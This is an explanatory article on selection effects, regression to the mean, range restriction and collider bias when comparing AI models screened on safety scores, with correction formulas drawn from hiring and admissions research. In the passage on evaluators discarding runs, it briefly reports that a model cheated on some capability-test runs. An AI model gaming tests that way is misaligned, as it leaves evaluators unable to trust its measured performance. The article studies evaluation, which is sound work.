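# Selection effects in comparing AI systems screened on safety scores

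## Screened and unscreened groups

A selection effect is a distortion in a comparison caused by the choice of what to compare. In AI evaluation, it arises when someone uses a safety score to decide which models, test prompts or test runs to keep, and a reader then compares those with unfiltered or differently filtered ones. Employers, universities and medical researchers faced the same problem long before language models existed, and much of the relevant statistics comes from them.

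Suppose developer A trains ten variants of a chat model (versions that differ in their training or settings), tests each on a set of harmful requests, and publishes the one that refused most often, with its score. Developer B trains one model and publishes it regardless of its score. A reader sees 93% for A and 92% for B and concludes that A's model is safer.

A's model may be safer than B's, but A published the best scorer of ten variants, and that selection can raise a score by itself. Suppose the ten variants are equally safe, each refusing 90% of harmful requests in the long run, and A tests each on its own random sample of 200 requests. Chance will spread the ten scores over several percentage points, and the highest will average a little above 93%. If A tested the published variant on another 200 requests, its expected score would be 90%. B's score was not raised by selection. If B's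 model refuses 92% in the long run, a reader who chose A's model for its higher score has chosen the less safe one, even though neither developer reported a false number.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) simulated nearly this case for Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes between anonymous answers. In their simulation, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because the weaker family's developer could test several variants privately and publish the best, while the stronger family had a single entry.

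### What a score is made of

*Implementation Science Workshop*, a commentary on care programmes for very frequent patients, describes any measured value as the true value plus or minus an element of chance. When a reading is extreme, the chance element is probably near the end of its range, and it probably won't be there at the next reading. This is why a lower blood pressure reading usually follows a very high one, even without treatment.

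The luck in a language model's score comes from the answers the model happens to sample, the prompts the test happens to contain, and the grader. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four small open models, twenty times each, varying the random seed and the temperature (the setting that controls how random the word choice is). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one verdict across the twenty tries. For one of the models, a single try agreed with the verdict from many tries 92.5% of the time. Some of this disagreement reflects the changes in temperature or errors by the grading model. Much of it will cancel out in an average over several hundred requests, but some will remain. When Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model in Chatbot Arena, the copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between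 them.

Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that comes from real differences rather than measurement noise. At a reliability of 1, A's top scorer would be its safest variant and would get the same score if tested again. At 0, as in the case above where all ten variants are equally safe, A's choice would be effectively random. Researchers can estimate reliability without knowing the true traits. For example, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) collected twenty answers per prompt from each of 150 small models and checked how closely the results from the odd-numbered answers matched those from the even-numbered ones.

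The screening score is the measured score that decides which candidates enter a comparison. A screened group is one whose members had to meet some condition on that score, and an unscreened group is one chosen without such a condition. The selection ratio is the share of candidates that pass the screen, which is one in ten for A. A fresh score is measured after selection, on material not used in the selection.

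A retest needs new material for each source of luck that could have affected the screen. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) ranked models on half of a benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half, which removes the advantage of a lucky set of tasks. Chang and colleagues wanted each model's failure rate on the prompts it handled worst, so they picked those prompts using half of the model's answers and measured the rate on the other half. This removes luck in the sampled answers but keeps the same prompts. If A reruns its winner on the same 200 requests, the new score likewise removes luck in the answers but not in the choice of requests.

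Regression to the mean is the tendency of cases picked for an extreme score to score less extremely when measured again. The winner's curse is the overstatement in the score of a candidate selected for scoring best. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which deals with systems that propose changes to themselves and keep the one that measures best, derives this overstatement as the regression to the mean of the selected candidate, provided the selection set is new. The derivation also covers a single candidate that only has to reach a pass mark. If the test is noisy but unbiased, the candidate's score is right on average across all attempts, but too high on average across the attempts it passes.

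Xu and colleagues point out that when a leaderboard ranks equally good models, luck makes the scores near the top too high and those near the bottom too low. Keeping the test questions secret does not prevent this, because the error comes from the finite number of tasks, not from anyone having seen them.

There is a dispute about how much the phrase "regression to the mean" explains. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* treats it as a universal consequence of imperfect correlation: students with very high midterm marks get less extreme final marks, on average, without having become less able. *Scientific Misunderstanding*, a reply, objects that the mean depends on which group the case is placed in. This matters here because A's winner falls back towards the average of A's own ten variants, not the average of every model on the market. If A's variants are all very good, the winner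 may fall back a little and still beat every competitor. Anyone correcting a published score therefore needs to know something about the variants it came from.

Screening also reduces the spread of a trait within a group. This is called range restriction, and it usually weakens the trait's correlations with other measures. Suppose a refusal test predicts misuse quite well across all the variants that developers train, but developers release only those that score above 95%. The test will seem to predict very little among the released models, and a critic could wrongly conclude that it never measured anything. Range restriction also affects the standardised difference (d), which is the gap between two group averages divided by a standard deviation. The same gap looks bigger when it is divided by the smaller standard deviation of a screened group.

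### Where selection enters

Developers select among model variants. For example, Singh and colleagues counted 27 variants that Meta tested privately on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. A hidden variant is one that a developer scores privately and never publishes.

Test designers select among prompts, and a set chosen because earlier models failed on its prompts is a challenge set. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on conversations that OpenAI built around cases its existing models did not yet handle well, and states that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

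Evaluators select among runs when they discard some of them. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, estimated the length of software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take humans. The estimate is about 11 hours if METR counts runs in which the model cheated as failures, 71 hours if it discards them, and over 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust, and they measure capability, not safety, but discarding runs because of something the model did can distort a safety score in the same way.

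Selecting prompts can create a screened group even when nobody has selected among the models. A prompt enters a challenge set only if the older model failed on it, regardless of how the newer model performs. OpenAI acknowledges this effect in its fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), saying that lower scores for earlier models are expected because the prompts were "designed to jailbreak earlier models."

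### Three questions a comparison may have to answer

A buyer wants to know which published model is safer. A researcher or regulator may want to know which developer's method produces safer models. Anyone responsible for the consequences wants to know how often each model will misbehave in use. People often have to answer all three questions from the same pair of scores, and screening can make those scores misleading for one question but not for another.

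Suppose now that A's ten variants really differ: their true refusal rates run from 85% to 94% in steps of one point, and the test is so long that luck hardly matters. A publishes the 94% variant. B's method yields models that refuse 92% on average, and its single model is typical. A buyer should take A's model, and the screening has helped the buyer by finding the safest of the ten variants. But although both scores are accurate, a third developer who wants to copy one of the two methods and can train only one model should copy B's, because A's method gives 89.5% on average.

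Whether a difference in scores counts as a trait or as luck depends on whether the question is about a particular model or the method used to train it. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that a small Llama model, after further training on the same data with the same settings, could end with a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the random seed. That was the most extreme case in the study, and some of the gap is noise from sampled answers. Any remaining difference between the trained models is a real trait for a user, who will use only one of them, but luck for someone judging the training method.

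Among the 150 models of Chang and colleagues, the choice of training data accounted for about half of the variation in how often a model complied with harmful prompts, and luck in this second sense, chance in the training runs, accounted for the rest. The estimate for training data has a wide interval, from 12% to 70%, and the models have only a billion parameters. *ufakzeka-1* (Teke, 2026) gives a cruder illustration from a one-person project. Three training runs of one recipe on identical data produced 3, 9 and 18 failures in 50 trials of whether the model got the user's name right. If two rival developers had published the runs with 3 and 18 failures, most readers would have looked to their methods to explain the difference.

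Scoring the selected systems again on new data does not remove this problem. In *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, Reimers and Gurevych (2018) compared a training method with itself. For each side, they trained 50 networks and picked the one that scored best on one set of data, then compared the two winners on another set. They did this a thousand times for each of seven language tasks. A significance test that should have found a difference in at most 5% of these comparisons found one in 9% to 29%, depending on the task. The two winning networks often did differ, so the test was not at fault, but it would be a mistake to attribute the difference to the training method. The networks were small and are long out of date, so the percentages won't carry over to today's models, but the argument doesn't depend on them. Reimers and Gurevych recommend training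 each method several times and comparing the whole distributions of scores.

Even "A is ahead of B" can mean more than one thing when there are hidden variants. It can mean that the published variant truly beats a given rival, or only that at least one of the developer's variants does. Yang and Chen (2026) examine the second claim in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* A large enough published margin can support that claim without establishing the first. Neither claim describes the developer's average variant, which the third developer above needed to know about. The required margin depends on the number of hidden variants and on how closely their scores move together, and outsiders usually know neither.

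How often a model misbehaves in use depends on what users ask. A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests on a fresh test may go wrong in one conversation in a thousand or one in a million, depending on how often users make such requests. Researchers at OpenAI have therefore tried replaying real conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describes how they keep the earlier messages and have the unreleased model write the next reply. This gives a rate of misbehaviour that they can check against real traffic after release. OpenAI reports that when it used WildChat, a public collection of a million older conversations, instead of private data, its predictions for three of its models were within roughly a factor of three on average. That is accurate enough to tell a common problem from a very rare one, but probably not to rank two models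 when one misbehaves half as often as the other.

### Four designs

When two groups of AI systems are compared, neither, one, or both may have been screened. If both were, the screening rule may have been the same or different. The table uses selection among variants as its example and assumes that prompts and runs are the same for all systems.

| Design | Example | Which published model is safer? | Which method gives safer models? |
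|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side screened | A and B each train one model and publish it whatever it scores | Published scores are right on average, though luck remains | Right on average, but one model per method is thin evidence |
| Both screened by one rule | A and B each publish the best of ten | Both published scores are too high, and the excess cancels only if variants and noise are alike on both sides; fresh scores remove it | Fresh scores compare the methods as ways of getting a best of ten, not as single training runs |
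| One side screened | A publishes the best of ten, B its only model | A's published score is too high; a fresh score removes the excess | Tilted towards A, even on fresh scores if A's variants really differ |
| Each side screened by its own rule | A publishes the best of ten, B the first variant to score above 90% | Both published scores are too high, by different amounts; fresh scores remove the excess | Tilted in a direction that nobody can work out without knowing both rules |

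Screening two developers' systems by the same rule does not guarantee a fair comparison. If developers A and B both publish the variants that score above 90% and withhold the rest, the rule removes a larger share of the weaker developer's variants, so the published variants make the two developers look more similar than they are.

The one-sided design is most misleading when the screened group also gets a treatment. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns that, without an equivalent comparison group, regression to the mean is easily mistaken for an effect of the programme. A developer would face the same problem after picking the variants with the worst safety scores, giving them extra training and testing them again. Their scores will improve on average even if the training did nothing. An equivalent group would be other variants that scored just as badly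 on the same test but got no extra training. The developer's remaining variants are not equivalent, because they were not selected for low scores.

B may have screened its model even though it trained only one. If B would have held the model back at a score below 90%, its published score is somewhat too high for the same reason as A's.

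## How screening changes averages, spreads and correlations

How far a screen moves an average depends on how few candidates pass, and on how closely the quantity being averaged goes together with passing. Let Y be any quantity measured on the candidates, and let S be 1 for a candidate that passes and 0 for one that fails. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, give the exact relation:

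average of Y among those that pass − average of Y among all = Cov(Y, S) / P(S = 1)

Cov(Y, S) is the covariance of Y and S, which is positive when the candidates that pass tend to have high values of Y. P(S = 1) is the selection ratio. The relation follows from algebra alone, so it holds for any distribution of scores. If Y is unrelated to passing, the covariance is zero and the screen does not change the average of Y.

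Pan and Pan needed this result for tests of whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answer. They gave models arithmetic problems with linked operations, made an edit, and checked whether the answer changed as the edit required. Some evaluators who run tests of this general kind report only the cases where the model's original answer was correct. In a run of 1,000 problems with the language model GLM-5.3, that restriction raised the rate at which answers changed as required by 7.4 percentage points. It raised the rate for the other three models too. About 43% of the GLM-5.3 gap is associated with the number of operations in a problem, probably because short problems are easier both to solve and to update. Pan and Pan leave the rest unexplained. The problems are artificial, and I would not expect the 7.4-point increase to carry over to ordinary language tasks, but even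 the seemingly harmless step of dropping wrong answers changed the average here.

### A normal score cut at a threshold

The general relation is of little use without knowing the covariance, but if the screening score follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), the selection ratio is enough.

Let X be the screening score, scaled to have average 0 and standard deviation 1 across the whole pool. Let c be the pass mark on this scale and p the share of the pool above it. Let φ(x) = e^(−x²/2) / √(2π) be the height, or density, of the bell curve at x.

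To get the average of those who pass, integrate x·φ(x) from c upwards and divide by p. The slope of φ at x is −x·φ(x), so the integral is simply φ(c). Call the result L:

L = φ(c) / p

Since the pool's average is 0, L is also the rise in the average. For the variance, integration by parts gives 1 + cL as the average of X² among those who pass. Subtracting the square of their average leaves

variance among those who pass = 1 + cL − L² = 1 − L(L − c)

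Suppose a second measure Y also has average 0 and standard deviation 1 in the pool, and its correlation with X is r. If the relation is linear, Y equals rX plus a remainder that averages zero at every level of X. The candidates that pass have an average of L on X, so their average on Y is rL. If the remainder also has the same variance at every level of X, the variance of Y among these candidates is 1 − r²L(L − c).

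*Moments Calculation For the Doubly Truncated Multivariate Normal Density* (Manjunath and Wilhelm, 2012) extends these results to any number of normal variables with upper and lower cutoffs. In one of its worked examples, a variable uncorrelated with the screened one has the same mean and variance after screening as before.

### Two developers with identical pools

Suppose developers A and B train identical large pools of variants. On a safety test, the variants in each pool refuse an average of 80% of harmful requests, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A releases only its top 20% of variants, while B releases all of its variants.

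Letting through 20% of models requires a pass mark of c = 0.84, or about 84.2% refusals. The normal density at c is 0.28, so L = 0.28 / 0.20 = 1.40. A's released models average 87% on the test and B's average 80%, a gap of 1.40 standard deviations, even though both developers' training produces the same distribution of scores.

All the released models then take a fresh test, which has the same average and spread in the full pools as the screening test and correlates 0.5 with it. A's models now average 83.5% and B's still average 80%, a gap of 0.70 standard deviations. A random model of A's beats a random model of B's 90% of the time on the screening test and about 70% of the time on the fresh test.

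If the fresh test measures the same trait as the screening test and is equally noisy, the correlation of 0.5 between them is their reliability, so half of the variance in each score comes from true differences between models. A's lead of 1.40 on the screening score then consists of a true difference of 0.70 between the published models and 0.70 of luck, which the fresh test does not reproduce. A buyer should still prefer A's models, but by 0.70 rather than 1.40, and neither part of the lead is evidence about A's training method.

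A correlation of 0.5 can also arise without noise, if both tests are perfectly reliable but measure partly different traits, such as refusing blunt requests and resisting jailbreaks. Then the leads of 1.40 and 0.70 are both real differences, the first in refusing blunt requests and the second in resisting jailbreaks. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator would have to repeat the screening test with new prompts of the same kind and see whether the lead stays at 1.40, which would show that it was not due to luck.

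A stricter screen raises the averages further, but with diminishing returns. The table assumes the same correlation of 0.5 and gives the first three results in standard deviations of the full pool.

| Share passing | Rise on screening score | Rise on fresh score | Spread of screening score among those that pass | Correlation among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
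| 20% | 1.40 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| 5% | 2.06 | 1.03 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1.33 | 0.31 | 0.18 |

These figures apply to screening that keeps a fixed share of a large pool. A developer who publishes the best of k variants needs a different formula, in which the expected rise depends on k.

### Smaller spreads and weaker correlations

The last two columns show range restriction. Among A's released models, the variance of the screening score is 1 − 1.40 × (1.40 − 0.84) = 0.22, so its standard deviation falls from 5 percentage points to 2.3, or 0.47 of what it was. The spread of the fresh score falls much less, to 0.90 of what it was, because A did not select on that score directly.

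The correlation between the two scores falls from 0.50 to 0.26. The slope of the line relating them has not changed, so an extra point on the screening test still predicts an extra half point on the fresh test, for A's models as well as B's. But A's models differ by only a few points on the screening test, while the scatter around the line is as wide as before, so the line explains a smaller share of the variation in their fresh scores. The new correlation is r times the shrunken spread of X divided by the shrunken spread of Y, or 0.5 × 0.47 / 0.90 = 0.26.

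The 0.26 is the right figure for choosing among A's released models, and the 0.50 is the right one for deciding which variants to release. Statisticians have formulas for estimating the 0.50 from the 0.26.

A narrow range of scores can lower correlations even when nobody has screened the models. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compares how well various benchmarks predict a language model's performance once developers have trained it to score other models' answers. Some benchmarks correlate at 0.8 or more with that performance. On the chat portion of the test, however, all the models score between 90% and 95%, and the correlations are relatively low, which the study attributes to the difficulty of telling such similar models apart. The low correlations are therefore weak evidence about whether those benchmarks would separate a good chat scorer from a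 bad one.

### The divisor in a standardised difference

The smaller spread also affects d, which depends on the standard deviation used as the divisor. In the example, A leads by 7 percentage points on the screening score. Dividing by B's standard deviation of 5 points, which is also that of the full pool, gives d = 1.40. Dividing by A's standard deviation of 2.3 points gives d = 2.99. Many researchers use a pooled standard deviation, which for two groups of equal size is the square root of the average of the two variances. Here that gives d = 1.79.

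On the fresh score the same three choices give 0.70, 0.78 and 0.74. The choice matters much less there because most of the spread remains after screening. Published d values of 2.99 and 0.70 could therefore describe the same two sets of models with no arithmetic error in either. Readers can work out whichever d they need from the gap in percentage points and both standard deviations, but usually not from a single reported d.

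### One pass mark for both developers

A shared pass mark makes two developers look more alike than they are, and the formulas show by how much. Now suppose the stronger developer's variants average 82.5% and the weaker developer's average 80%, both with a standard deviation of 5 points. Both release every variant that scores above 85%, which is one standard deviation above the weaker developer's average.

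About 16% of the weaker developer's variants pass, and those average 1.53 standard deviations above the weaker pool's average. The pass mark is only half a standard deviation above the stronger developer's own average, so about 31% of its variants pass, and those average 1.64 on the same scale. The true gap between the developers is 0.50 standard deviations (2.5 percentage points), but among the variants that pass it is only 0.12 (0.6 percentage points).

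Fresh scores recover part of the difference between developers that is lost in the screening scores. In the earlier case, where both tests measure the same trait with a reliability of 0.5 and the difference between the pools is entirely real, the released models differ by 0.31 standard deviations on a fresh test. This is their true difference, and it is larger than the screening scores suggested because the weaker developer's variants needed more luck to pass. Luck adds 0.76 to the average screening score of that developer's released models, but only 0.57 to that of the stronger developer's. A shared pass mark therefore makes the screening scores understate the real difference between the released models, whereas they exaggerated it when only A screened.

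The 0.31 figure is the relevant one for a buyer, while comparing methods requires the 0.50, which can't be measured directly by testing only the released models. The pass rates would help a great deal, since 31% against 16% is a clear sign of a better pool, but a developer that keeps its failures private won't publish its pass rate either.

Employers meet a similar problem when they give a second test only to applicants who passed a first. Roth, Bobko and colleagues (2001), in *Prior Selection Causes Biased Estimates of Standardized Ethnic Group Differences*, simulated such hiring systems and found that the second test underestimated the differences between groups. The underestimate could reach 30% to 70% under unfavourable conditions, such as when few applicants passed the first test.

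Releasing a fixed share of a pool has a different effect from releasing every system above a fixed score. If two developers each release the top 20% of their own pools, both averages rise by 1.40 standard deviations and the gap between them stays at 0.50. The gap stays the same only if the pools are equally spread out, because the rise in percentage points is L (here 1.40) times the pool's standard deviation. If the pools have the same average but standard deviations of 5 and 8 points, the developer with the wider spread will publish scores that average 4.2 points higher.

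### Comparing only the extremes

Some researchers keep both ends of the score range and drop the middle. To learn whether a safety score correlates with another property that is expensive to measure, a researcher might take the safest and least safe quarters of a long list of models and measure the property only in those. Psychologists have done this with people for more than a century, and *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach* (Preacher, Rucker and colleagues, 2005) examines how it affects the results.

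Keeping only the models with high or low screening scores makes correlations too large. Removing the middle half of a normal distribution raises the variance of the screening score from 1 to 1.86. The slope of the regression line stays the same, as it did under range restriction, but the models are spread further along the line, so a correlation of 0.30 in the full group becomes about 0.39. Preacher and colleagues note that the formula for correcting range restriction also corrects this inflation, although they had not seen anyone use it that way in recent work.

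Preacher (2015) writes in *Extreme Groups Designs* that both the slope and the covariance are unaffected. That can't be right for the covariance, because it equals the slope times the variance of the screening score, so in this example it rises from 0.30 to 0.56.

The design is useful when a researcher can measure only a fixed number of cases, because picking them from the extremes gives a better chance of detecting that a relation exists. For comparing the two groups' averages, the best choice is roughly the top and bottom 27%. Preacher and colleagues accept this but object to quoting the resulting correlation or d as the strength of the relation in the full population. They recommend reporting the slope in raw units instead.

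They also argue that extreme scores are no more trustworthy than middling ones. In their example of a 15-item scale, the reliability is 0.81 for everyone and 0.88 for the two extreme quarters combined, but only 0.35 within either extreme quarter. The combined figure is higher because putting two distant groups together increases the real variation, without making any single score more accurate. On a retest, both groups will score closer to the middle. The top and bottom quarters of a normal distribution differ by 2.54 standard deviations on the score used to pick them, and by 1.27 on a fresh score correlated 0.5 with it.

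An extreme-groups study also can't show whether the relation is a straight line, because it leaves out the middle cases that would reveal a bend.

### Selection on a common effect

Screening can create a correlation where there was none. Joseph Berkson described this effect in hospital patients in 1946, though he was not the first to notice it, and it is now called Berkson's paradox or collider bias. *Why entanglement?* (2022), a paper on quantum entanglement, simplifies his example to a ward that admits only patients with symptoms caused by one of two rare viruses. A patient in the ward who doesn't have the first virus must have the second. Anyone who studied only the ward might conclude that avoiding one infection causes the other, even if the two are unrelated in the town outside.

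Suppose a developer trains 400 model variants. Half are safe and half are capable, and the two traits are independent. The developer releases every variant that is safe, capable or both, and withholds the rest.

| | Safe | Unsafe | Share safe among all trained | Share safe among released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable | 100, released | 100, released | 50% | 50% |
| Not capable | 100, released | 100, withheld | 50% | 100% |

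Among the released models, all of those that aren't capable are safe, but only half of the capable ones are. The correlation between safety and capability is −0.5. The release rule produced this whole pattern, but an outsider would see a trade-off and might conclude that making models more capable makes them less safe. If the developer had instead required a model to be both safe and capable, it would have released only the 100 models in the top left cell, and there would be no apparent trade-off.

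Luck and true safety show the same pattern, because both contribute to a screening score. They are unrelated in the pools of A and B. Among A's released models, with a reliability of 0.5, the correlation between them is −0.64, because the less safe a variant was, the more luck it needed to pass. Preacher and colleagues find a correlation of −0.62 in the top quarter of their 15-item example. They show that this makes reliability computed within a screened group close to meaningless, since two standard definitions give −0.23 and 1.75 in that quarter, when reliability should lie between 0 and 1.

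Some correlations on real leaderboards reverse sign in ways that look like Berkson's paradox, though the cause is hard to prove. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) studied the Open LLM Leaderboard, which scored openly available models on six benchmarks. Across all 4,576 models, scores on MATH, a mathematics test, and MuSR, a reasoning test, had a correlation of about 0.50. Among the 188 models with public scores for every subtask, a group that overrepresents well-known models, the correlation was −0.64. In that subset, no weighted average of the two scores can correlate above 0.42 with both of them, so a ranking based on such an average would reflect at least one of the scores poorly.

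Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to the different mix of model sizes in the two groups. I doubt this, because the correlations still have opposite signs when size is held constant: +0.32 in the full leaderboard and −0.625 in the subset. They say that selection or styles of training may also contribute. If models tend to become well known for being good at one thing or the other, Berkson's mechanism would produce a negative correlation like this, but nobody has shown that the 188 models were selected that way.

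### What the formulas assume

Pan and Pan's relation and the table of 400 variants need no assumption about the shape of any distribution. The rule that a second measure rises by r times the rise in the first needs a straight-line relation but not a normal distribution. The formula for the weakened correlation needs a straight-line relation and equal scatter around the line at every level. Calculating L and the remaining variance from the pass mark alone, as in the examples of the top 20% and of the shared pass mark, assumes a normal distribution. The figure of 0.39 for extreme groups also assumes one.

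Safety scores can be far from normally distributed. A refusal rate can't exceed 100%, and most variants in a pool may score just below that, with a tail of much worse ones. Suppose the shortfalls from 100% follow an exponential distribution, so that larger shortfalls are steadily rarer. Keeping the best 20% then raises the average by 0.89 standard deviations, compared with 1.40 for a normal distribution, and reduces the spread to 0.06 of its original value, compared with 0.47. If the long tail is at the top instead, as it might be for a capability score with a few outstanding variants, the average rises by 1.61 standard deviations and the spread does not shrink.

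A nonlinear relation between two tests can cause larger errors. For example, a screening test might identify bad models reliably but fail to rank the good ones, so that differences in score above 80% have no bearing on how often a model misbehaves in use. The correlation across the whole pool might still be 0.5 because of the bad models, and the formula would then predict a lead of 0.70 for A's top 20% on a measure of actual misbehaviour. They would lead B's unscreened pool, because A has removed the bad variants, but by no more than if A had released everything above 80%.

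## Corrections tested on hiring and admissions records

In the example of developer A, the screening score and the fresh score correlated at 0.26 among the released models, but at 0.50 across all of A's variants. Psychologists have been estimating the correlation in a full group from the correlation among its selected members since Karl Pearson published correction formulas in 1903, mostly using records of job applicants and students.

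Hiring and admissions records are suitable for testing corrections because selection removes only part of the data. A university has an entrance test score for everyone who applied, but grades only for the people it admitted. In *Selection and academic success of medical students in Hamburg, Germany*, only 22.7% of applicants enrolled and produced results. The university wants to know how well its test predicts grades across all applicants, but it can only measure this among the students it admitted. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* notes that the psychologist Cyril Burt called confusing the two a "time-honoured fallacy", and criticises researchers for still drawing gloomy conclusions about admission tests from uncorrected correlations.

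Testing a correction directly requires an organisation that tests its applicants and then accepts them regardless of their scores. Few organisations do this, so most of the evidence is about whether researchers put the right numbers into the formulas.

### Selection on the score itself

In 1949 the psychologist Robert Thorndike set out the standard cases of range restriction, building on work by Pearson and later by Lawley (Pfaffel, Schober and Spiel, *Correction for Range Restrictions*). His Case II covers selection directly on X, the score whose predictive value is in question. Let r′ be the correlation between X and a later outcome Y among those admitted, and let U be the standard deviation of X among all applicants divided by its standard deviation among those admitted.

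The formula relies on the slope of the line that predicts Y from X and the scatter of Y around it, neither of which changes under selection on X. Setting each equal before and after selection, and dividing one equation by the other, gives

r / √(1 − r²) = U × r′ / √(1 − r′²)

and solving for r, the correlation among all applicants, gives

r = r′U / √(1 + r′²(U² − 1))

For A's released models, r′ is 0.26. Screening reduced the spread of the screening score to 0.47 of its original value, so U is 2.14. The formula's numerator is 0.556 and its denominator is 1.114, which gives 0.50, the correct value.

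Gross and Fleischman, in *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*, state that the formula requires a straight-line relation with even scatter and selection that depends on X alone. The correction can fail completely if the line bends. Suppose an entrance test identifies the weakest applicants but can't rank the others, and the university admits only people well above the bend. The correlation among its students is then zero, and the formula leaves it at zero however large U is, even though the test identified the weakest applicants.

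### Selection on something else that was recorded

Often the organisation selected people on a different variable, Z. A university might admit students on school grades and then ask whether an aptitude test X, which it ignored, would also predict degree results. This is Thorndike's Case III. It needs all three correlations among the admitted students, plus U for school grades, written here as U_Z:

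r = [r′_XY + r′_XZ r′_YZ (U_Z² − 1)] / √{[1 + r′_XZ²(U_Z² − 1)] × [1 + r′_YZ²(U_Z² − 1)]}

Suppose the university took the top 20% of applicants by school grades, so that U_Z is 2.14. Among its students, the aptitude test correlates 0.25 with degree results, and school grades correlate 0.26 with both the test and degree results. The formula then gives a correlation of 0.40 between the aptitude test and degree results among all applicants.

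Using the wrong case here would produce a large error. The spread of aptitude test scores has shrunk by only a tenth, because the university did not select on them. Putting that shrinkage into the Case II formula would give 0.28, while using the much larger shrinkage of school grades would give 0.48.

Many institutions select on several variables at once, and the Pearson-Lawley correction extends the same reasoning to them. *Predictive validity of admission tests and educational attainment on preclinical academic performance* applies it to medical schools that chose students by both school grades and test scores. The researcher first finds the weights b that best predict the outcome from the selection variables among enrolled students. If A is the table (matrix) of variances and covariances of those variables among all applicants, and A′ the same table among enrolled students, then

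covariances of the selection variables with the outcome, among all applicants = A b

variance of the outcome among all applicants = its variance among enrolled students + bᵀ(A − A′)b

Dividing the covariances by the matching standard deviations gives the corrected correlations. With a single selection variable, the result is Case II again.

A researcher can also treat the rejected applicants' outcomes as missing data. The Hamburg study did this with multiple imputation, alongside Thorndike's formula. Multiple imputation fills in each missing outcome several times with plausible values and averages the results. This can be convenient when the outcome is pass or fail, and *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* investigates that case. But imputation bases these values on data from the admitted students. If the university also selected on something it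 never recorded, the imputed values will be wrong for the same reason as the corrected correlations.

### Selection on something unrecorded

Case IV is for researchers who don't know how the organisation chose. Hunter and Schmidt proposed it in 2004. It needs the spread of X among applicants and among those admitted, and the reliability of X, and it has four steps:

1. Work out how much the spread of true scores on X has shrunk. If u is the ratio of the restricted to the unrestricted spread (1/U) and R is the reliability among applicants, the ratio for true scores is √[(u² − (1 − R)) / R].
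2. Estimate the correlation that error-free scores on X would have with the outcome among those admitted, by dividing r′ by the square root of the reliability in that group, which is 1 − (1 − R)/u².
3. Apply the Case II formula, with the inverse of the ratio from step 1 as U.
4. Multiply by √R to return to the test as it really is, noise included.

With r′ = 0.26, u = 0.90 and R = 0.80, the result is 0.30.

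The method needs so little information because it assumes that the unknown basis of selection is related to the outcome only through X. According to *Revisiting Case IV*, this assumption is untestable and may be hard to meet, and earlier simulations missed the full extent of the bias that results when it is violated. *Estimating Unattenuated Correlations With Limited Information About Selection Variables* compares Case IV with two alternatives, but these need either the raw data on the selection variables or their variances and covariances.

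Researchers have used Case IV even where nobody was rejected. In *Admission testing for higher education*, the applicants selected themselves by not enrolling or by dropping out later. Such decisions are probably related to later grades in ways the admission test doesn't capture. For instance, someone may leave because of poor motivation, which would affect grades at any test score.

### The dispute over employment tests

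The most thorough argument about these corrections concerns hiring. In this field, validity means the correlation between a selection method and job performance. A summary by Schmidt and Hunter in 1998 put the validity of cognitive ability tests at 0.51, after correcting both for range restriction and for noise in supervisors' ratings. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argued that researchers had been overcorrecting for decades, and admitted that they had used and taught the same methods themselves. (The journal printed the paper in 2022, the date that the replies give.)

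They object mainly to where U came from. In a predictive study, the researcher tests applicants and follows up those who are hired, so the spread of scores may be known for both groups. In a concurrent study, the researcher tests current employees, so there is no applicant spread. Researchers pooling many studies usually calculated U from a few predictive ones and applied it to all of them. But typically about 80% of the studies were concurrent, and in those the test could not have affected hiring because employees took it after they were hired.

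Any restriction in a concurrent study must then be indirect, and Sackett and colleagues calculated that this would reduce the spread of test scores only slightly. If an employer hires half of all applicants strictly by test score, the spread falls to 0.60 of its original value, so U is 1.67. If it hires half by another method that correlates 0.50 with the test, the spread falls only to 0.92. They found no two kinds of selection methods that correlated much above 0.50.

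They also criticised estimates of U based on hiring rates, which assume that the employer selected only on the test. They checked this assumption using data from 174 American colleges on the SAT, a university admission test. The colleges offered places to 62% of applicants on average, which would imply a U of 1.54 if they had selected on SAT scores alone. The measured U averaged 1.2. A U of 1.54 would correct a correlation of 0.30 to 0.44, while a U of 1.2 would correct it to 0.35.

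Some inputs were not based on data. One pooled study of job interviews assumed that employers in its concurrent studies had hired 5% of applicants, although its predictive studies indicated a rate of about 50%. It estimated the validity of structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same treatment, at 0.70. Sackett and colleagues lowered this estimate to 0.45, and to 0.42 after averaging it with the result of an older analysis.

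| Selection method | Validity in the 1998 summary | Revised by Sackett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge tests | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample tests | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability tests | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Integrity tests | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interviews | 0.38 | 0.19 |
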